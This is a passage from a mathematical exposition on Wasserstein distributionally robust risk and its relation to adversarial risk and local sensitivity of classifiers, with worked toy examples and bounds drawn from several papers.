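worst risk within ρ of the true distribution ≤ λρ² + (sample average of the inner supremum) + an error of order 1/√N

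The ball on the left is centred on the true distribution rather than the sample, so the certificate covers both sampling error and a later shift in the distribution.

A fixed price leaves the radius open. As ρ² grows, the certificate rises along a straight line, while the true worst risk follows a concave curve. Leaving the sampling error aside, the two touch at the radius that the adversary happens to use at that price, which is the root mean square of the moves. Sinha and colleagues write that they "give up the requirement that we wish a prescribed amount" of robustness. The toy predictor at λ = 5 shows the cost:

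| Radius ρ | Exact distributional risk | Certificate at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.71 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

A tight bound at ρ = 2 requires lowering the transport penalty to about 2.4. In the toy case any penalty above 1 works, but in a network a lower penalty can remove the single peak. Gradient steps may then stop below the true supremum, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Sinha and colleagues therefore promise only small to moderate robustness. Against large perturbations, their method did worse than other forms of adversarial training.

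In their experiments on handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues chose a penalty at which the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images, so the guarantee for the inner problem didn't cover the other 2%. In their plots, the certificate lies above the measured worst test loss and is close to it near the achieved radius, but the plots leave out the sampling error. That error grows with the network's complexity, and they concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use. Applying the duality formula to a test set removes the error term, but the result then covers only shifts of that test set, not shifts of the population it was drawn from.

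### The ball as a confidence set

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a statistical justification for the size of ρ. They choose it so that the ball around the sample contains the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Whenever it does, the true risk of every predictor is at most its worst risk over the ball. This includes a predictor chosen after looking at the data, so the bound protects against the optimizer's curse. They also describe the ball as a goodness-of-fit test, because it contains the distributions that the sample gives no strong reason to reject.

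The argument depends on a theorem by Fournier and Guillin about how quickly a sample approaches the distribution it was drawn from, measured in Wasserstein distance. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) adapts the theorem for networks that estimate the unknown parameters of a simulation, assuming the data have a finite moment of order above 2p. The constants depend on the dimension of the data.

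For inputs with n values, where n is above 2, the W_1 radius shrinks like N^(−1/n), which is slower in higher dimensions. Halving the typical distance to the nearest sample takes twice as many samples on a line, four times as many on a plane, and 2^n times as many in n dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues explain in their 2019 tutorial that even someone who knew the true distribution and placed N points as well as possible could not, in general, beat this rate.

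For small colour photographs, more data barely shrink the radius. CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training images with n = 3,072 values each, and 50,000^(−1/3,072) is about 0.996. If the formula held all the way down to one image, 50,000 images would shrink the radius by less than half a percent. Halving it would take about 10^925 times as many images. The formula is valid only for large samples and has an unknown constant in front, so 0.996 indicates how slowly the radius shrinks, not its size. Photographs may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. With 30 dimensions the factor would be 0.70, which is still a small reduction for 50,000 images.

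### Guarantees that avoid the dimension

The confidence set imposes a stronger condition than a predictor requires. A sample is close in W_1 only if it gives nearly the right average for every function with slope at most 1, including functions unrelated to the predictor's loss. But the average of one fixed function with limited variance typically has an error of order 1/√N in any number of dimensions.

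Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses this difference. For p between 1 and 2 and a radius of order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, he proves that with high probability every predictor in the class satisfies

true risk ≤ distributional risk around the sample + a remainder of order 1/N

The ball doesn't have to contain the true distribution to correct for sampling error. For small ρ, the excess distributional risk is roughly ρ times a measure of how much the loss varies with the input, and the same measure limits how far the sample average can be from the true risk. A ball with a radius on the order of 1/√N, which is about 0.0045 for 50,000 images, can therefore roughly offset any underestimate due to sampling.

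Earlier results reached this rate under other restrictions. As Gao recounts, Blanchet and colleagues looked for the smallest ball containing at least one distribution whose best predictor is also best for the true population, but their guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit and the dimension stays fixed. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtained a finite-sample version for linear models and p = 1. More recently, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proved a bound with a radius of order 1/√N for linear predictors of a quantile, such as the value that nine in ten outcomes fall below.

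Gao's theorem requires assumptions about the data distribution, and its constants still depend on the complexity of the class of predictors, so the dimension can still affect the result indirectly. He finds this dependence mild in several applications. The theorem is a convincing answer to the objection about sampling error.

The theorem does not justify using the same ball against real shifts, because it concerns the risk on the population that supplied the sample. The ball's radius shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so it cannot represent the effect of a new scanner, which stays the same however many old images the hospital holds. A radius for such a shift has to come from knowledge of scanners. If the shift has size ρ and the sample lies within r of the old population, the triangle inequality puts the new population within ρ + r of the sample. In high dimensions, this bound again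 depends on the slow rate at which r shrinks as the sample grows. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues avoids adding the two distances but has a sampling-error term instead.

### Recent upper bounds

The simplest upper bound on distributional risk is the ordinary risk plus ρ times the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. This bound holds for every p, but a steep region far from the data can make it very loose, and it is infinite if the slope is unbounded. Estimates based on the slopes at the data points are often closer for small ρ, but Chu points out that they are not true upper bounds.

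Chu's alternative starts with a growth curve for each data point, which gives the largest rise in the loss when that point moves by at most t. He takes the maximum of these curves at each t, plots it against t^p, and finds the smallest concave curve that lies on or above the result. The value of this concave curve at ρ^p is an upper bound on the excess distributional risk. A separate construction, which averages over the data points' curves, gives a lower bound. Neither bound requires the loss to be smooth or to have a limited slope.

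For example, suppose all the data are at 0, the loss is √|x|, and p = 1. The loss is infinitely steep at 0, so the slope bound is infinite. The growth curve √t is already concave, so Chu's bound is √ρ, or 0.1 at ρ = 0.01. Moving all the mass a distance ρ raises the risk by exactly this amount.

The upper bound is looser when data points differ in fragility, because it treats them all as being as fragile as the worst. In the toy case with ρ = 1 and p = 2, the growth curves are t² for the exact prediction and 8t + t² for the one that is off by 4. Chu's bounds on the excess are 5 and 9, and the true value is 6.66. The gap could be much wider in a data set with one very fragile point among thousands.

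Exact growth curves are infeasible to compute for large networks, so Chu replaces them with a concave bound for each layer and combines the bounds. Consider a sigmoid layer, which squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. For a change of 8 in the largest input value, the slope bound on the change in an output is 2, although outputs can differ by at most 1. Chu's bound is 0.96. For a change of 0.1, the two bounds are nearly equal, at 0.02500 and 0.02499. The improvement comes mostly from large moves, which a finite-p budget permits for a small part of the mass.

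The layer method also has a drawback that the original bound avoids. It covers every p by bounding the case p = 1, where the ball is largest, so with squared error and unbounded inputs it gives no finite bound, even for p = 2, where the distributional risk is finite. When Chu uses his certificates to bound the risk on new data, the budget again shrinks only at the rate N^(−1/n).

These bounds apply to whatever loss a developer chooses, and a bound on cross-entropy does not bound the number of mistakes. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) therefore uses the count of errors as the loss in D_ρ and defines robust accuracy as one minus the result. Chu's upper bound allows losses with jumps, so it works for this one too. If the bound plus the ordinary error rate is at most 5%, the error rate is at most 5% for every distribution in the ball around the data.

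## The case that both belong to one family

In adversarial risk, the adversary can move each input by at most ε, while in distributional risk it has a budget ρ to share among inputs. When the Wasserstein order p is ∞, the Wasserstein distance depends only on the longest move, so the shared budget becomes a cap on each move. Staib and Jegelka proved that the two risks are equal in this case in their 2017 paper *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*.

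### Adversarial risk is distributional risk at p = ∞

In symbols, the result is

E_P[ sup over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x′), y) ] = sup over Q with W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ L(f(x), y) ]

The left side is the adversarial risk at radius ε, and the right side is the distributional risk with p = ∞ and ρ = ε.

The right side is at least as large as the left. Let T(x, y) be the point within ε of x where the loss is highest. T is a transport map, a rule that sends all the mass at a point to one destination. Applying T to every data point while keeping the labels fixed gives a distribution P*, whose average loss is the adversarial risk. No mass has moved farther than ε, so P* lies in the ball on the right side.

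For the reverse inequality, take any Q in that ball. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε exactly when some coupling moves no mass farther than ε. Under that coupling, every x′ lies within ε of the x it came from and has the same label, so the loss at x′ is at most the worst loss in the ε-ball around x. Averaging over the coupling shows that the risk under Q is at most the adversarial risk.

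If the W_∞ distance between two distributions is at most ε, then some coupling moves nothing farther than ε. This needs proof because W_∞ is an infimum, which may not be reached. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, take couplings whose longest moves are at most ε + 1/k and let k grow. They assume that some subsequence of the random moves converges, but bounded random moves need not have a convergent subsequence. The proof is easy to fix by using the couplings instead. The couplings of two fixed distributions form a compact set, so a subsequence of them converges, and the limit moves nothing farther than ε.

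Whether the budget covers the whole distribution or each class separately matters at p = 2 but not at p = ∞, because a cap on every move also caps every move within a class. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk Under Misspecified Models*, prove that the equality also holds for real-valued labels, provided that the loss and the predictor are continuous and the data are bounded.

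### When the worst loss has an average

The proof took for granted that each ball contains a worst point and that the worst loss has an average. Both assumptions can fail.

The equation does not require the loss to attain a maximum in the ball. Suppose all the data sit at 0, ε = 1, and the loss is |x| for |x| < 1 and 0 elsewhere. The loss in the ball gets arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. The adversary can move the data to 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so both sides of the equation are 1, although no distribution attains that risk.

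A more serious problem is that the worst loss may have no average. A function has an average only if it is measurable, which means that the set of inputs where it exceeds any given level has a well-defined probability. The worst loss is a supremum over uncountably many points, which may not be measurable even if the loss itself is. Pydi and Jog prove that this happens for error counts. The standard theory assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which one can build from open sets in countably many steps. For every ε there is a Borel set that stops being Borel when one adds all points within ε of it. If a classifier errs on exactly that set, its adversarial error rate is undefined in the standard theory.

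Pydi and Jog solve the problem by extending the probability distribution to a slightly larger collection of sets. They then obtain the following conditions on the loss as a function of the input.

| Condition on the loss | Result |
|---|---|
| Upper semi-analytic, which includes every Borel measurable loss | The adversarial risk exists and equals the distributional risk at p = ∞ |
| Upper semicontinuous, which means that the loss takes the higher value at a jump | A transport map also produces a distribution that attains this risk |
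| Count of errors, with Borel decision regions | The equality holds and a transport map attains the risk |

Losses used in practice meet the first condition, so engineers can ignore measurability. Theorists still have to address it because, according to Pydi and Jog, neglecting it has led to incorrect proofs.

A popular shortcut slightly changes the definition of adversarial error by counting an input as attackable if its distance to the error region is at most ε. The set of such inputs is always closed and therefore measurable, but it can be too large. For example, if the errors occur strictly between 0 and 1 and all the data sit at −ε, the distance to the error region is exactly ε, yet no error is within reach. The shortcut then gives an error rate of 100%, while the true adversarial error rate is 0. The two rates agree whenever the classes have probability densities.

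### A limit on every classifier

The equality lets researchers use optimal transport to answer questions about attacks on single inputs. One such question is how low the adversarial error rate can go, whatever the classifier. For two equally common classes, Pydi and Jog report the answer from earlier work as

lowest adversarial error rate = ½ × (1 − D)

where D is the smallest share of mass that must travel farther than 2ε when a plan turns one class's distribution into the other's. The distance is 2ε because the adversary can move two inputs from opposite classes to a shared midpoint if they are at most 2ε apart, and no classifier can then be right about both.

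For example, suppose one class sits entirely at 0, the other has half its mass at 1 and half at 3, and ε = 0.5. A plan can match half of the first class with the mass at 1, which is within 2ε, but it must move the other half to 3. D is therefore ½, so every classifier has an adversarial error rate of at least 25%. A classifier that switches just above 0.5 achieves this minimum because it fails only on the inputs that started at 1.

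Pydi and Jog extend the formula to classes of unequal frequency. They also show that, in Euclidean space, an adversary who must commit to shifted class distributions before seeing the classifier can do as much damage as one who sees it first. In the example, the adversary can move everything at 0 and at 1 to 0.5 in advance, and even the best classifier then errs 25% of the time.

### Lower orders give higher risks

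For finite p, the distributional risk is usually higher than the adversarial risk at the same radius. It is never lower, because W_p never decreases as p rises, so lowering p at a fixed radius only adds distributions to the ball and cannot reduce the highest risk over it. Khim and Loh conclude that the distributional risk at any order is an upper bound on the adversarial risk at the same radius, as do Staib and Jegelka. If a developer proves that the distributional risk is at most 5%, the adversarial risk is also at most 5%.

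The two adversaries can cause very different error rates. Suppose a classifier gets every input right, and the inputs' distances from the decision boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An adversary that can move each input by at most ε = 0.01 can push only the nearest 1% across. A Wasserstein adversary with p = 2 and ρ = 0.01 can move the near inputs farther by leaving the distant ones in place. Pushing every input within distance t across the boundary requires a mean squared movement of t³/3, which can be at most ρ² = 0.0001, so t is about 0.067 and the error rate is about 6.7%. With p = 1, the error rate is about 14.1%.

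Khim and Loh regard this extra strictness as a drawback if the aim is to withstand attacks on single inputs. Their example is a linear classifier f with labels y of +1 or −1 and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero when the classifier is correct with a margin of at least 1. If the weights have a dual norm of 2, moving an input by 0.1 lowers y·f(x) by at most 0.2. If 90% of inputs have a margin of at least 1.2, their loss stays at zero, and the average loss rises by at most 0.02. At p = 1 with ρ = 0.1, the adversary can instead move a tiny fraction of the probability mass very far, where the loss rises by 2 for every unit of distance. The excess distributional risk is then 0.2, regardless of the margins.

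Staib and Jegelka see an advantage in the same strictness. If the sample lies within r of the true population in W_p, the distributional risk around the sample at budget r + ε is an upper bound on the adversarial risk on the population at ε. This follows from the triangle inequality, but for images r shrinks too slowly as the sample grows for the bound to be very useful in practice.

### One adversary with different budgets

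At finite p, the adversary can sometimes gain by splitting the mass at one point between two destinations, which an attacker who alters single inputs cannot do. This difference is minor. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, proves that splitting adds nothing if no single point has positive probability and the risk changes continuously with the distribution. In a finite sample, every data point has positive probability, so the first condition fails, but Staib and Jegelka bound the effect of splitting. If the loss has slope at most s and no point moves farther than m, forbidding splits lowers the worst-case risk over n data points by at most s × m/n.

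Apart from that small error, both risks have the form

sup of E[ L(f(T(x, y)), y) ] over all transport maps T with (E[ ‖T(x, y) − x‖^p ])^(1/p) ≤ ρ

where the constraint at p = ∞ means that no move exceeds ρ. The adversary alters inputs one at a time in every case, and p affects only how freely the adversary can save on some inputs to spend more on others. This is the best argument for treating the two risks as one family, because it identifies a single parameter that turns one into the other.

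### The slope at small radii

For small budgets, the effect of p has an exact formula. Let g(x, y) be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the fastest rise in the loss per unit of movement. Bartl and colleagues prove that for 1 < p < ∞,

D_ρ(f) = R(f) + ρ × (E_P[ g^q ])^(1/q) + a remainder that shrinks faster than ρ

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor after ρ is the L^q norm of g, a q-th-power average.

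The exponent q comes from Hölder's inequality. If the adversary moves an input a small distance t in the steepest direction, the loss rises by about g × t. The adversary maximizes the average of g × t while keeping the L^p norm of t at or below ρ. By Hölder's inequality, this average is at most ρ times the L^q norm of g, and the adversary reaches that limit by making t proportional to g^(1/(p − 1)). At p = 2, an input with twice the slope therefore moves twice as far, and as p grows, the distances become more equal.

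Suppose the slope g is 1 on 99% of inputs and 100 on the remaining 1%, and the loss is nowhere steeper than 100.

| Order p | Rise in risk per unit of ρ | Move of the 99% | Move of the 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1.99 | ρ | ρ |
| 4 | 3.66 | 0.65ρ | 3.0ρ |
| 2 | 10.05 | 0.10ρ | 9.95ρ |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100ρ |

Suppose the loss has slope 1 at 99% of inputs and slope 100 at the other 1%. Adversarial risk uses the mean of the slopes, 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. Distributional risk uses their root mean square under W_2, √(0.99 + 0.01 × 10,000) ≈ 10.05, and their maximum, 100, under W_1. The few fragile inputs therefore affect adversarial risk much less than distributional risk at low orders, which they dominate.

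The theorem excludes p = ∞ and p = 1, so it does not cover the first and last rows. At p = ∞, the result can instead be derived from the equality with adversarial risk. The largest increase in the loss near each input, divided by ε, tends to g as ε shrinks. The mean of these ratios tends to the mean of g, provided that a single function with a finite average bounds them all for small ε.

At p = 1, the maximum of g over the data can give the wrong slope. Suppose all the data sit at 0 and the loss is x²/(1 + x²), which is flat at 0. The maximum of g is then 0, but moving a fraction ρ of the mass to x = 1 uses a budget of ρ and raises the risk by ρ/2. Since a long move uses no more budget per unit of distance than a short one, the adversary can move a small amount of mass far from the data even with a tiny budget. The correct slope is the largest average rate of increase in the loss from a data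 point to any other point. In the table this is also 100, because the loss is never steeper than that.

For the orders it covers, the theorem also requires the gradient to be continuous and to grow no faster than the (p − 1)-th power of the input's size, which rules out squared error with linear predictors for p below 2. A count of errors doesn't meet these conditions because it is discontinuous. In the example of inputs spread evenly up to the boundary, the W_2 error rate grows like ρ^(2/3), which is steeper near zero than any straight line. Bartl and colleagues also assume that the norm applied to the gradient has no flat sides. For l∞ nudges that norm is l1, which does have them, so the theorem as stated excludes l∞, the most common norm for images.

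One proposal is to use the slope to measure a neural network's robustness, since calculating it requires no attack. The slope has the same weakness at flat points as the gradient formula for local sensitivity.

The family depends on measuring distance by transport, as a comparison with Kullback–Leibler balls shows. Bartl and colleagues cite a result by Lam that the worst risk over a Kullback–Leibler ball rises, at first, in proportion to the standard deviation of the loss across the data. The gradient doesn't affect this initial rise. If all the data sit at one point, the standard deviation is zero and the worst risk doesn't rise at all, even if a tiny change to the input would cause a very large loss.

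The same paper contains a result that might discourage someone from training for very small shifts. When ρ is small, the worst risk of a predictor that minimises the ordinary risk rises with ρ at the same rate as that of a predictor that minimises the distributional risk at ρ, so retraining brings no first-order gain. This assumes that if several predictors tie for the lowest ordinary risk, the developer picks the one with the smallest slope. With large neural networks, many predictors may nearly tie, and the choice among them could matter a great deal.

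### Adding curvature

A straight line is accurate only for small budgets. Sauldubois derives the next term and a method for obtaining further ones. For inputs that are single numbers and p = 2, his formula for an average loss becomes

D_ρ(f) ≈ R(f) + ρ × √E[g²] + (ρ²/2) × E[ L″ × g² ] / E[g²]

where L″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input. The last term is the average curvature, with more weight on the inputs that the adversary moves farthest. Bartl and colleagues had already found an upper bound of second order, and Sauldubois turns it into an exact expansion. By his own account, even the third-order formula is too intricate to be of much use.

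In his numerical example, the straight line clearly departs from the true value once the radius passes 0.25, while the second-order formula stays close. This threshold applies only to that example, since the useful range depends on the scale of the data and the curvature of the loss.

His conditions are restrictive. No single point may have positive probability, the slope must stay away from zero, and the problem must satisfy a concavity condition. For an average loss, strong concavity in the input is enough to satisfy the concavity condition, but squared error is convex. The toy predictor f(x) = x, with errors of 0 and 4 on two equally likely cases, violates all three conditions. The formula still gives the exact known answer, (√8 + ρ)², or about 8 + 5.66ρ + ρ². At ρ = 1, the straight-line approximation gives 13.66 and the full formula gives 14.66. The example shows that the conditions are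 sufficient for the expansion but not necessary.

### Linear regression in closed form

Linear regression with squared error needs no approximation. Let r₁, …, r_n be the residuals, the differences between the predictions and the true values, and let c be the radius times the dual norm of the weights. A nudge of the full radius changes a prediction by at most c. Stefansson and colleagues give both risks in closed form:

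- At p = ∞, the risk is the mean of (|r_i| + c)².
- At p = 2, the risk is (√(mean of r_i²) + c)².

If the residuals are 0, 0, 0 and 4, the ordinary risk is 4. With c = 0.5 and p = ∞, every residual grows by 0.5, and the risk is (3 × 0.25 + 20.25)/4 = 5.25. With the same c and p = 2, the root mean square of the residuals grows from 2 to 2.5, and the risk is 2.5² = 6.25. The W_2 adversary leaves the three zero residuals unchanged and uses the whole budget to raise the last residual from 4 to 5.

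Expanding the squares shows that both risks equal the ordinary risk plus c² plus 2c times an average residual. That average is the mean absolute residual (here 1) for adversarial risk and the root mean square (here 2) for W_2. The two averages are equal only if all residuals have the same size, so a few large errors widen the gap between the risks. Orders between 2 and ∞ give risks between these two. At p = 4, the risk is about 5.57, and the adversary raises the three zero residuals by 0.27 each and the large one by 0.70.

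Members of the family can rank predictors differently. Suppose a second predictor has weights of the same size but misses every case by 1.9. Its adversarial risk and W_2 risk are both 2.4² = 5.76. The first predictor is therefore better on adversarial risk, at 5.25 against 5.76, but worse on W_2 risk, at 6.25 against 5.76.

They also share useful properties. At p = 2 with l∞ nudges, minimising the risk is equivalent to the square-root Lasso, an established regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. At p = ∞ it is adversarial training. Statisticians already knew that both methods work without an estimate of how noisy the data are, and Stefansson and colleagues prove the same for every order from 2 to ∞. The budget must exceed a ratio in which the noise appears in both numerator and denominator, so doubling the noise leaves this threshold unchanged. With bounded inputs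 and normally distributed noise, a suitable budget makes the mean squared error between the fitted and noise-free values on the training inputs shrink like 1/√n at every order. Under stronger assumptions it shrinks like 1/n. The fact that one proof covers all these methods is good evidence that they share more than notation.

### Including changes in the output

So far the adversary has raised a loss, but local sensitivity compares the predictor's outputs at x and x′. An ordinary distributional risk cannot express this comparison because it depends only on the distribution after the inputs move, not on where each input started. Suppose half the inputs are at 0, half are at 1, and all have the same label. If f(0) and f(1) differ, an adversary who swaps the two halves changes the predictor's output on every input but leaves the distribution, and therefore the risk, unchanged.

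Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, solve this by replacing each data point (x, y) with a triple (x, x, y) that contains the input twice. The adversary may move the first copy at the usual cost, but changing the second copy or the label has infinite cost. After the move, the triple is (x′, x, y), and the quantity the adversary tries to increase can depend on all three parts. In the swap above, every triple now contains both the old and the new position.

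Several training methods fit this form, each with its own quantity:

- Standard adversarial training uses the loss at x plus a multiple of the loss at x′.
- TRADES uses the loss at x plus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs at x′ and x.
- MART, a later variant of TRADES, gives the divergence more weight when the network assigns a low probability to the correct class.

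The original methods cap each move at ε, whereas the basic version of the new framework limits the average cost of the moves. To connect them, Bui and colleagues assign infinite cost to every move longer than ε, and prove that the distributional problem then has the same solution as the original one. Intuitively, if no move exceeds ε, their average cannot exceed ε either, so a limit of ε on the average is redundant. With that limit, the dual formula minimises, over λ ≥ 0, the sum of λε and the average of the adversary's best result after subtracting λ times the cost of the move. At λ = 0 this is the average of the worst values within ε. A positive λ adds λε and subtracts at most λε from any permitted result, so it cannot lower the total. Most of the technical work is proving that the dual formula still holds when some costs are infinite, because the theory they build on assumes bounded costs.

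Making the transport cost beyond ε finite instead of infinite gives new versions of all three methods, in which the adversary can perturb some images by more than ε by perturbing others less.

### What the family leaves out

The equality at p = ∞ concerns adversarial risk, not local sensitivity. With triples, one can get closer to local sensitivity by maximizing the average change in output, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, while moving each input by at most ε. This maximum is the mean of S_ε(x) over the data. The extended family therefore includes mean local sensitivity, but not the sensitivity at a particular input or the maximum sensitivity over all inputs.

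The equality applies to the constant-in-the-ball definition of adversarial risk because the transport preserves labels. Pydi and Jog note that under this definition, the risk can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. The exact-in-the-ball version would need a transport rule that updates labels as points move.

The choice of loss can also hide changes in the output. Suppose that, within ε of every input, one network's probability for the correct class ranges from 0.6 at the input to 0.99 elsewhere, while another network's probability stays at 0.99. If the loss counts errors, both networks have zero adversarial risk at radius ε and therefore zero distributional risk at p = ∞. But their local sensitivity, measured on the probability for the correct class, is 0.39 for the first network and 0 for the second.

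## Does low local sensitivity guarantee low risk under distribution shift?

Low local sensitivity does not by itself guarantee low risk under distribution shift. A classifier's scores can be constant within ε of every input in the data while a distribution shift of the same size, ρ = ε, raises its error rate from zero to 25% or 50%. For every finite p, such a shift can move some mass much farther than ε, beyond the ball that local sensitivity covers.

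### Spending the budget on the nearest errors

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, work out exactly how much damage a shared budget can do when the loss counts errors and labels stay fixed. For each input, let d be the distance to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong under that input's label, with d = 0 if the input is already an error. Moving an amount of mass v across that distance uses v × d^p of the budget and adds v to the error rate. The adversary gains nothing by moving mass any farther, so the problem becomes

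maximise Σ v_i subject to Σ v_i × d_i^p ≤ ρ^p and 0 ≤ v_i ≤ the mass at input i

This is a fractional knapsack problem, which is solved by taking the items with the most value per unit of weight first and a fraction of the last item if the whole doesn't fit. Here all mass has the same value, so the adversary starts with the inputs closest to an error and works outwards until the budget runs out. Ho-Nguyen and Wright treat p = 1, and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* uses the same kind of allocation for every finite order.

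Suppose ten inputs each carry 10% of the mass. The classifier gets one of them wrong, and the two correct inputs closest to an error are 0.2 and 0.4 away from one. An adversary with a W_1 budget of 0.05 can move the input at 0.2, which uses 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and leaves 0.03. Moving all of the input at 0.4 would take 0.04, so the adversary moves three quarters of its mass, and the error rate rises from 10% to 27.5%. A W_2 budget of 0.05 allows a mean squared distance of 0.05² = 0.0025. Moving all of the nearest input would take 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, so the adversary moves five eighths of its mass, and the error rate rises to 16.25%. If no input can move farther than 0.05, no correct input can reach an error, and the rate stays at 10%.

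Suppose that every input lies exactly 2ε from an error and that the scores do not change within ε of any input. Local sensitivity at radius ε is then zero at every input. If the Wasserstein radius ρ also equals ε, the accuracy under the worst shift depends only on the order of the Wasserstein distance.

| Order p | Limit on the share q that crosses | Largest q | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
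| ∞ | No move may exceed ε | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | q × (2ε)² ≤ ε² | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | q × 2ε ≤ ε | 50% | 50% |

Testing within ε cannot distinguish this classifier from one whose errors lie 100ε away, but distributional risk can, because the second classifier would lose only 1% of its accuracy at p = 1. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for a small enough W_1 budget ρ, the worst error rate is the ordinary error rate plus ρ/η, where η is the smallest distance to an error among the correctly classified inputs. Minimising distributional risk therefore favours the largest η among the classifiers with the fewest errors. Minimising adversarial risk need not, because every classifier with no errors within ε scores zero. The theorem applies only when the budget is too small to push even one whole data point across the boundary, which for 50,000 equally weighted images means less than η/50,000.

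### Losses that grow faster than the cost of moving

With squared error, the gap between the two measures can be infinite. Take the predictor f(x) = 0.001x, whose output changes by 0.001ε when any input moves by ε. Its adversarial risk is finite, since each residual grows by at most 0.001ε, but its distributional risk under W_1 is infinite for every positive budget.

The first toy example had the same problem at p = 1, and the calculation extends to other orders. If the adversary moves a fraction q of the mass, the budget lets that mass travel a distance of ρ/q^(1/p). The squared change in the prediction, weighted by q, is then

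q × (0.001ρ)² / q^(2/p) = (0.001ρ)² × q^(1 − 2/p)

For p below 2 the exponent is negative, so the expression grows without limit as q shrinks. At p = 2 the exponent is zero and the expression stays at (0.001ρ)². This is why Stefansson and colleagues leave out orders below 2.

Making the predictor flatter does not help, because any nonzero slope gives the same result. Limiting how far an input can move does help. Suppose all the inputs sit at one end of a range 1,000 units wide and the predictions are exact. With ρ = 1, the adversary does the most damage by moving a thousandth of the mass across the whole range, which raises the mean squared error to 0.001. This distributional risk is a thousand times the adversarial risk at ε = 1, which is 0.000001, but it is finite and small.

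Images have a bounded range, so no l∞ move can exceed 1. For a linear predictor with exact predictions and ε = ρ = 8/255, the W_1 risk is therefore at most 1/ε (about 32) times the adversarial risk. An infinite distributional risk is a valid objection to using W_1 with squared error on unbounded data, but on images it mostly results from omitting the bound on pixel values.

### Shifts that change the labels

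A constant predictor has zero local sensitivity at every radius and every input, but its error rate can still rise under distribution shift. For example, a program that reports "healthy" for every patient has an error rate of 10% in a population where 10% are ill. If a shift may change labels, and each change counts as a distance of 1, then a shift within a W_1 distance of 0.05 can change 5% of all labels from "healthy" to "ill". This raises the error rate to 15%, as it would if the disease became more common. A shift within the same W_2 distance can change only 0.05² = 0.25% of labels, which raises the error rate to 10.25%.

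Moving the inputs would have no effect here, and further smoothing could not improve the program. Label-preserving transport, which Ho-Nguyen and Wright also use, excludes shifts that change the labels.

### What survives for bounded losses

If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, adversarial risk does limit distributional risk:

D_ρ(f) ≤ (adversarial risk at ε) + (ρ/ε)^p

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove this for p = 1 and a loss that counts failures. The same proof works for every finite p:

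1. Take any distribution Q in the Wasserstein ball and a coupling with the original whose average of distance^p is at most ρ^p. If no coupling reaches the minimum, one can come as close as desired.
2. The share of mass that moves farther than ε is at most (ρ/ε)^p. A larger share would by itself push the average of distance^p above ρ^p. This step is Markov's inequality.
3. Mass that moves at most ε incurs no more than the worst loss in the ball around its starting point. On average, this contributes at most the adversarial risk.
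4. Mass that moves farther incurs a loss of at most 1, so it contributes at most its share.

If the loss lies between 0 and a finite limit B, the second term becomes B × (ρ/ε)^p. Squared error on unbounded data has no such limit, so the bound does not apply to the previous counterexample.

The usefulness of the bound depends on how much smaller ρ is than ε. The table gives the second term.

| ρ as a share of ε | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
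|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 1/10 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

When ρ = ε, the bound is trivial because no error rate can exceed 100%. When ρ = ε/10 and p = 2, a shift adds at most one percentage point. For a classifier tested at ε = 8/255, this is a W_2 shift of 0.8/255, less than one step on the brightness scale.

This figure is pessimistic for shifts that change every input in the same way. If a new scanner darkens every image by five steps, the W_2 distance is at most 5/255 in the l∞ norm, and the bound adds as much as 39 percentage points to the adversarial risk. But no image has moved by more than 8/255, so the adversarial risk alone already bounds the risk on the darkened images. The extra term is necessary only if some inputs may move farther than ε.

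Without further information, no smaller second term is valid. Suppose a share A of the inputs are already errors and every other input is barely more than ε from an error. The adversarial error rate at ε is then A, but the adversary can push a further share of nearly (ρ/ε)^p across the boundary, or all the remaining correct inputs if their share is smaller than that.

The classifier whose inputs all lie 2ε from an error also attains the bound if the radius is chosen better. Its adversarial error rate is zero at every radius below 2ε, so when ρ = ε, a radius just under 2ε gives a bound just above (½)^p. The exact value is (½)^p, which is 50% for p = 1 and 25% for p = 2. A developer who tested only at ε would learn nothing about this shift, even though the classifier is good enough to support a useful guarantee.

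Campi and colleagues allow the ball around a data point to include changes to the label, so their bound also covers the constant predictor, which reports "healthy" for everyone. Changing a label counts as a distance of 1. As long as the radius is below 1, the constant predictor's adversarial error rate is 10%. The bound is 10% plus 0.05 divided by the radius, which approaches the true value of 15% as the radius approaches 1. At a radius of 1, every label can change, so the adversarial error rate jumps to 100% and the bound becomes useless.

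### One radius or all of them

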